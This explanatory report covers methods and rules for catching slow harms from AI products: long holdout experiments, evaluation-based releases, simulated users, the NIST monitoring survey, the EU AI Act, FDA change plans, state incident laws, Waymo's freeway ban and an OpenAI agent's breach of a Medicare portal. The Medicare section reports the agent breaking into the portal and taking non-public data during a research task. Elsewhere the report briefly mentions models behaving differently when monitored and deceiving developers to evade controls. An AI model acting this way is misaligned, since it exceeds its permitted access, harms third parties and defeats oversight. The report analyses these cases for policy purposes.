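Researchers can separate a change's immediate effect from the effect of what people learn over time by giving both groups the same version at the end. Suppose one group sees four advertisements per page for 12 weeks and another sees two, and then both see three. If the first group now clicks 5% less often, the difference must come from what people learned, because the pages are the same. A chatbot developer could give people a warm or a neutral model for three months, then give everyone the neutral one. Any remaining difference in how much the two groups rely on it would come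 from habits they had formed.

Sigerson and colleagues say that Google found a simple exponential curve described the effects of such advertising experiments well. The effect rises steeply at first and then levels off:

effect at time t = L(1 − e^(−t/k))

where L is the final effect and k sets how slowly people learn. If k is eight weeks, 39% of the final effect has appeared after four weeks and 78% after twelve. Researchers can therefore fit the curve to early results and estimate L without waiting for it. The estimate is unreliable while the curve is still close to a straight line, since a small effect that people learn quickly and a large one that they learn slowly look much the same. On mobile phones, Google found that the learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

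Holdouts also have practical drawbacks. Engineers have to maintain two versions of the product, and the old one may stop working with new features. Companies tend to end experiments early when the results are very good or very bad, so those that run for a year are unrepresentative. An AI developer that kept updating the main model would soon be comparing the holdout with a model that had changed in many ways.

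### Pooling many experiments

A company that has completed many long experiments can use them to predict the long-term effects of the next one. Hartog, Lei and colleagues did this with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash in *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026). They treated each measure in each experiment as one data point and used the effects from days 6 to 19 to predict the effect on day 55.

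The surrogate index estimates how people's outcomes develop, whereas this method estimates how the effects of changes develop. The two can differ; for example, food orders might rise every winter while the effect of a new menu design stays the same. In the DoorDash data, effects and outcomes followed detectably different trends (p = 0.00002), which is evidence against the surrogate index's assumptions.

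Hartog and colleagues also match each new experiment with the past ones whose early effects looked most similar, and fit the prediction only to those. In about 77% of roughly 1,000 statistical tests, the closest experiments followed a different pattern from the rest. The method predicted effects on day 55 more accurately than simpler alternatives. The researchers couldn't compare it with the surrogate index itself, which requires data on individual users, so they compared it with versions adapted to group averages.

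Fifty-five days is still a short time for a harm such as social withdrawal. The method also needs many completed experiments that recorded the outcome of interest. Sigerson and colleagues say many companies have too few even for ordinary business measures.

Chance can also make the past experiments look more informative than they are. If one group happens to include more enthusiastic users, it will score higher both in the first week and two months later, even if the change did nothing. Across hundreds of experiments, early and late effects would then appear to be related. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. Chance differences between the groups in one half are independent of those in the other, so only a real relationship should remain.

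### Releasing a change on evaluations alone

Offline evaluations are faster than any experiment on users because nobody has to use the new version. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines when their results are good enough for a developer to skip the A/B test. Developers usually check an evaluation by comparing its automated grades with human ones. Schultzberg argues that, to decide on a release, they should instead check whether past changes that raised the evaluation score also improved the outcome among users. This property is called trial-level surrogacy because each past change counts as one trial.

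It differs from the surrogacy that Athey and colleagues require. Suppose one update lengthens answers with useful explanation and users solve more problems, while another lengthens them with padding and users solve fewer. Within each experiment, answer length might account for the whole effect. But learning that a third update lengthens answers would not tell the developer whether it will help.

Schultzberg works through an invented example of a customer-support assistant. The outcome is the share of problems it solves without a human taking over or the customer returning within seven days. In the example, changes in the evaluation score explain 60% of the variation in the real effects of past updates. If an update raises the evaluation score by x percentage points, the prediction is:

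predicted effect on users = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The true effect typically differs from this prediction by about 0.22 points (one standard deviation). At x = 2.94, the predicted effect is 0.28 points, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so there is a 10% chance that the update has no effect or does harm. A developer who accepts a 10% risk would release updates that gain at least 2.94 points, reject those that lose at least 3.02, and run an A/B test on everything in between. Under this rule, the developer would release 14% of updates and reject 6% without an A/B test, and the other 80% would still need one.

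These thresholds apply only to the invented example, so a developer would have to calculate its own from past updates and allow for noise in both measurements. In the example's raw data, noise would make the evaluation appear to explain only 24% of the variation, although the true figure is 60%.

A biased grader causes a worse problem. Suppose an update raises the share of good answers by 2 percentage points, but the automated grader is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer in the new version's style. The evaluation would show a loss of 0.25 points. Running more test questions would not help, because the grader would make the same mistake on them. Having people grade answers from both versions would reveal the bias.

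Developers also can't safely combine results from different kinds of change. Schultzberg shows that evaluation scores and outcomes can be unrelated within each of two groups of updates, such as prompt edits and new models, yet appear strongly related when the groups are combined (81% of the variation explained). This happens if one group scores higher on both measures for unrelated reasons.

Schultzberg also applied the method to real data from 183 headline tests by the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. By the method's calculation, a headline change needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to be released without an A/B test, so every change would have gone to a test.

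This result shows that the rule can detect an uninformative evaluation, but it provides little evidence about evaluations of AI systems. Clarity was a poor choice for predicting clicks because a vague headline can make people curious. Schultzberg chose it partly to show that a precise measurement can still be a bad predictor.

A developer that releases updates based on evaluations alone no longer collects the data needed to check whether the rule still works. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, updates with large gains on the evaluation stopped helping users, as could happen if engineers learned to satisfy the grader. The share of released updates that did no good rose to 31%, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the updates that still went through A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs. Running A/B tests on a random 40% of the updates that would otherwise have skipped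 them detected it in 96%.

Even a perfect rule of this kind would only predict the result of an A/B test. If the test measures satisfaction after a week, the developer still has to work out how that satisfaction relates to later outcomes.

### Simulated users

Some companies hope to save more time by using language models to simulate users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats the model's responses as surrogates for human ones. A developer first collects human and simulated responses to the same changes, fits a formula that predicts the human responses from the simulated ones, and then applies it to simulated responses to a new change. This requires the same two assumptions as before. The simulated response has to capture everything about the change that affects people, and its relationship to human responses has to stay the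 same.

Persson and colleagues tried this on 417 Upworthy tests that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. Questions lowered the share of people who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. A language model that estimated the click rates predicted a drop of only 0.045 points, or 39% of the actual drop. The best-performing conversion formula raised the estimate to 0.079 points. They say this closes the gap because the remaining difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is still about a third too small.

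Clicks happen within seconds, so predicting a long-term effect from simulated responses would take two steps. The simulated responses would have to predict people's short-term responses, such as clicks, and those would have to predict the long-term outcome. Persson and colleagues warn that this combines two sets of surrogate assumptions and is harder to justify than either alone. If each step independently had a 90% chance of getting the direction of an effect right, the final prediction would have the right direction about 82% of the time.

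Developers can check the conversion formula on old changes, but a formula that passes may still fail on a new kind of change. Simulated users are therefore least trustworthy for changes that nobody has tried on people, which is where they would save the most effort. They may still help developers find obvious faults before a trial begins.

### Which harms these methods can reach

Surrogates are most useful for harms that are common, begin early and resemble something the developer has already followed for a long time. If a company has surveyed users about loneliness at two weeks and at one year in thirty past experiments, it could make a reasonable estimate of whether its next change in tone will make people lonelier. The workshop participants found that the short-term version of an outcome is often hard to improve on as a surrogate, so the company should probably start by asking about loneliness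 at two weeks. Early engagement would be a poor surrogate, since the appeal of a warm model faded within a month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

The long-term effects of a permanent update are harder to predict than those of a single treatment, because the update continues to affect people after the short test ends. A developer can't use data from the first two weeks to predict the model's effects in month six unless later effects follow a pattern the developer has seen before.

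Rare harms are also hard to predict because there are few cases to learn from. Even complete records of the 50 cases in the earlier example, one for every 20,000 users, would provide little evidence about which early signs predict the harm, and the signs may differ from case to case.

These methods can't predict a new harm for which nobody has past outcome data. Suppose a company introduces a feature that imitates a dead relative's voice. It may have data on how satisfied people were with other voices and how long they kept their subscriptions, but none on how people grieve, so no statistical adjustment can predict how the feature will affect grieving.

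The outcomes that companies have recorded can also improve when users are harmed. Sigerson and colleagues' standard problem is predicting how many people will use a service each day six months later. A chatbot that makes people dependent on it could do very well on that measure. Better surrogates for continued use would then lead the developer to the most harmful version faster.

A surrogate can also stop predicting long-term effects once people optimize for it. One workshop participant described a case in which activity after seven days had predicted activity after 60 days. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without improving the service. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even if a company can run only a few.

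### Withholding a safety fix

A long-term experiment is hardest to defend when the change is meant to protect people. Suppose a developer believes that an update will stop its model from reinforcing delusions. Keeping 1% of users on the old version for a year would expose them to a danger that the developer knows about and could remove within a day. Most of these users would never know they were in an experiment, unlike patients in a drug trial, who agree that they may get a placebo.

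The developer doesn't yet know whether the fix is safe. In CAST, patients on placebo missed a treatment that had appeared to work, but they died at less than half the rate of those who received it. Without the placebo group, doctors could easily have blamed the extra deaths on the patients' heart disease. A fix for delusions might similarly make the model so guarded that people in distress leave and use a worse chatbot. If everyone gets the fix at once, the developer may never detect this harm.

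This is a good reason for a holdout only while there is real doubt about whether the fix does more good than harm. It wouldn't justify leaving some users with a model that recommends lethal doses of a medicine. The holdout also has to be large enough to show whether the fix works. Suppose a service has ten million users, and that 40 in every 100,000 come to serious harm each year with the old version and 30 with the new one. Over a year, a 1% holdout would lead to ten extra cases of serious harm, yet have only about an even chance of showing that the fix works.

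Facebook's experiment with quality rules comes fairly close to withholding a safety fix. For two years, Facebook gave a random group of users less protection than others against clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. The result supported keeping the rules, and the likely harm to each person was small. Withholding protection from people at risk of suicide would be much harder to justify, even if the developer learned just as much.

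A developer can reduce the risk by giving the fix to users in a random order over a few weeks, and by deciding in advance how many serious cases would end the comparison. This would reveal quick effects but not slow ones. To study slow effects without leaving anyone unprotected, the developer could randomly assign users to two versions of the fix for a year. It would learn which version was better, though not whether either was better than the old model.

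## What practitioners report and what regulators require

Most AI developers decide for themselves whether to run long experiments on users and how closely to monitor a system after releasing it. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked people who work on monitoring what made it difficult. Rao and colleagues published the answers in March 2026 as report AI 800-4 of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

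### A survey of the people who monitor AI

The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one each for 33 federal agency staff, 26 invited outside experts, and 157 members of a wider NIST group. These figures add up to 216, although the report also gives a total of over 250. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted what they had read and heard into six categories of monitoring.

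| Category | Question | A difficulty that practitioners or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to compare it with are missing or arrive late |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and are its answers good? | Little research covers how people and AI systems affect each other |
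| Security | Can it resist attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Rules change and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Incident logs miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

The participants' broadest complaint was that they had no trusted standards to monitor against. They were often unsure what to measure, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

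Many practitioners found it hard to detect drift, a gradual change in a system's performance or in the requests it receives. A bank that uses a model to predict which borrowers will default may wait two years to learn whether the predictions were right. Until then, the bank can see whether its applicants have changed, but not whether the model is making more mistakes.

One participant asked how frequent interventions affect monitoring for drift. Suppose a filter blocks slightly more harmless requests each month because users' requests are changing, and the developer keeps loosening the threshold to compensate. The false-positive rate stays flat, so the filter looks stable even though it lets through more and more dangerous requests.

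Participants also wanted to know how people change as they use AI, and how those changes then affect the system's behavior. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Their review stopped in June 2025, so it could not include the 2026 trials of chatbot users.

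Participants repeatedly mentioned weak incentives. Companies have little reason to publicise their own incidents, and customers may not want to pay for monitoring. Researchers inside organisations also face delays. One participant said a study could wait months for permission to start, even if it was exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

Nobody had settled how often to monitor. Participants asked whether a fixed schedule or particular events should trigger a new evaluation. Another open question in the papers was when to stop re-evaluating an old model. The right frequency probably depends on the harm. Checking every hour makes sense for a filter that might fail suddenly, but hourly measurements of loneliness would mostly record noise.

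A survey like this is good evidence that the difficulties exist. If a validated method for monitoring chatbots were in wide use, some of the 200 or so participants would probably have named it. It is much weaker evidence about how common each difficulty is, because the participants were not a random sample. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 described themselves as academic researchers. Counting remarks measures what people talked about, which may differ from what causes the most harm. Expert opinion also cannot establish that a proposed method works. Rao and colleagues add that suitable methods may already exist in other fields under other names.

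The report covers AI systems and the components they interact with directly, and leaves out wider social and economic trends. Under its sixth category, a developer might measure how often a chatbot discourages people from seeing their friends, but not whether people across a whole country see their friends less.

### Monitoring and reporting under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than NIST by making monitoring a legal requirement. Article 72 of its AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names, to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. They must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and lending, and some AI in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is usually not classed as high-risk, even if many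 lonely people use it. However, a separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider must report it as soon as it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or widespread legal infringements. The first report may be incomplete.

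Because indirect harm counts, months of use that ended in a hospital admission could qualify as a reportable incident. To report it, the provider would have to hear about the admission and connect it with the system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but it can't provide that warning when nobody recognises the harm as an incident.

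Under Article 73, a provider must also tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A provider that needs to roll back a model quickly should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

It is unclear when these duties begin. Article 73 formally applies from August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement*, an entry in a database of technology laws, reports that both articles have applied since that day to AI in certain regulated products. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

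The amending law also exempts systems on the market before those dates unless their design later changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the exemption the same way. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. These provisions seem to leave few providers, if any, with a duty that authorities could enforce in 2026.

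The exemption could also discourage safety improvements. A company that redesigns an old hiring system in 2028 to make it safer may bring it under the Act, whereas leaving it unchanged would keep it exempt.

Some parts of the amending law could help with slow harms. The law makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office can order companies to keep data it needs to check compliance. A harm that took a year to appear may be impossible to investigate without records from when it began.

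Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that can readily produce nonconsensual sexual images of real people or child sexual abuse material, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This rule is not limited to high-risk systems. After release, the safeguards must also correct misuse that people observe or report, but the Act sets no maximum failure rate.

### Approving changes in advance

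US rules for medical devices deal more directly with changes to a system. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers instead ask the FDA to authorise a range of changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release a listed change without applying again if the change passes the plan's tests.

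Suppose a program detects eye disease in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new cameras, provided the program still finds at least 90% of diseased eyes and wrongly flags no more than 12% of healthy ones. The manufacturer and the FDA would have agreed on these limits before seeing the results of the retraining.

If each update is allowed to perform one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall ten points over ten updates without breaking the rule. Comparing every update with the version the FDA first authorised would prevent this.

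A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. Unless it includes monitoring doctors, it also won't reveal that they are gradually examining photographs less carefully because they trust the program. A separate rule requires manufacturers to tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Most general chatbots aren't medical devices, so neither rule covers them.

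### California and New York

Two US states have passed incident-reporting laws for the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

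SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's parameters and loss of control of a model, but only if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

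New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that bring it close to California's law. From January 1, 2027, large developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

Neither law would cover the earlier example, in which a product harms 50 of its million users. Those 50 people fall ill separately over many months, so there is no single catastrophic incident to report.

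| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Does it cover slow harm with no single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Having a system on the market | Continuous | Possibly, if the monitoring plan measures it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident with a likely causal link | 15 days, with shorter limits for some incidents | Only once it leads to a serious outcome |
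| FDA change control plan | Device manufacturers that choose to have one | A change listed in the plan | Tests before release | Only if the plan includes follow-up |
| FDA device reporting | Device manufacturers | Death or serious injury the device may have caused, and some malfunctions | Usually 30 days | Only once it leads to a serious outcome |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
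| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No |

Most of these rules are triggered by an event, and proposals for AI incident reporting would similarly require reports only for severe incidents. Article 72 is the exception, but it applies only to high-risk systems and mainly concerns their performance.

### Restricting where driverless cars may go

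California regulates driverless cars much more closely than chatbots. Alphabet's Waymo began carrying passengers on the state's freeways without a driver in November 2025. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so the DMV acted on a warning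 sign without waiting for an injury.

Rules adopted in April let the DMV act with this precision. According to its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in certain weather. Because these limits can be adjusted by degree, Waymo's cars could keep carrying passengers on city streets, whereas the export-control order on Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone.

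The rules also require companies to report how many miles their vehicles travel. Crash counts can mislead without that figure. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes recorded in the state by November 19, but Waymo has by far the largest robotaxi service. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, while the company's crash rate per million miles has been falling.

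Miles are a poor measure of exposure to this fault, however. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million freeway miles, meets 1,000 closed construction zones and enters 15 of them. That is only 1.5 errors per million miles, but the cars fail at 1.5% of closures, which would worry anyone working in one. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Because that figure is an average, it can be accurate even if the DMV's concern about construction zones may also be justified.

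California's DMV has banned Waymo robotaxis from freeways until the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action after May. The DMV therefore has good reason to ask for more evidence, but the conditions it announced don't include a numerical standard. By the rule of three, passing 300 closures without an error would rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 closures.

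The DMV's rules require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to carry the public in ordinary cars. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 60 per million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year covers that distance in about four years, and plenty of bad drivers go that long without a crash. The DMV also requires a detailed safety case, so it doesn't rely on mileage alone.

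### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI tested an agent, a model that can take actions such as browsing websites, by asking it to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents released to the Australian parliament that show how long it took for news of the breach to be passed on.

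| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

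OpenAI found the Medicare web portal breach only while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI started the review after its agents attacked other companies' platforms. OpenAI then took another 29 days to notify Australia and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed the notice to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it until the next day.

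A 15-day deadline starting when OpenAI recorded the incident would have brought the notification forward by 14 days, to August 27. A 72-hour deadline would have brought it forward by 26 days. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days of the delay, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also gives it little reason to search its logs, since finding an incident would start the deadline. A law would have to require companies to search their logs to shorten the time before they learn of an incident.

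*Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the Australian government’s systems also failed to detect the breach and that the government’s investigation would examine why.

The reporting rules described above would probably not have applied to this breach. No one was injured, so the breach doesn't fit SB 53's definition of a loss-of-control incident. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the European market, and this was an internal agent in a test. A law limited to released products would not cover similar incidents.

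Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament such notifications were voluntary and they would welcome a law requiring them. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models.

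### Binding rules now or validated methods first

The Medicare delay is a strong argument for acting now. A company that can choose when to report may take weeks to prepare its account while the affected organisation still has an open vulnerability. The NIST workshops suggest that competition and weak incentives will keep many companies from volunteering information. Waiting also makes it harder to validate methods, because researchers need incident records and usage data that only the companies have. If a company doesn't record which model version each person used in 2026, nobody investigating a slow harm in 2028 can reconstruct that history.

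The case for waiting draws on the EU's experience. The preamble to its amending law says that late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight made compliance more burdensome than expected. The EU then postponed the rules. Its guidance on incident reporting was due by August 2, 2025, but a draft didn't appear until that September. Guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, isn't due until September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules begin. Companies that tried to comply early would have had to guess what regulators wanted.

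A premature rule can also make systems less safe. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim for it. A developer could comply with a 2% legal cap on false positives by loosening its filter. If a law set a minimum score on a test of responses to distressed users, developers might train models to pass the test without making users healthier.

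These objections are strongest against rules that set one test or threshold for everyone. They are weaker against requirements to report known breaches, keep version records and preserve faulty models, because none of these depends on a validated measure of harm. However, longer records reduce privacy, and many trivial reports could make the serious ones harder to notice.

The law could also require developers to set their own limits before each major change and tell a regulator what they will do if the change exceeds them. This would apply the main idea of the FDA's change control plans without setting one threshold for every product. Developers would be tempted to choose lenient limits, so the regulator would need the power to reject them and staff who could recognise a weak plan. When Australia announced its new regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the people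 qualified to test models and investigate incidents would come from (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).
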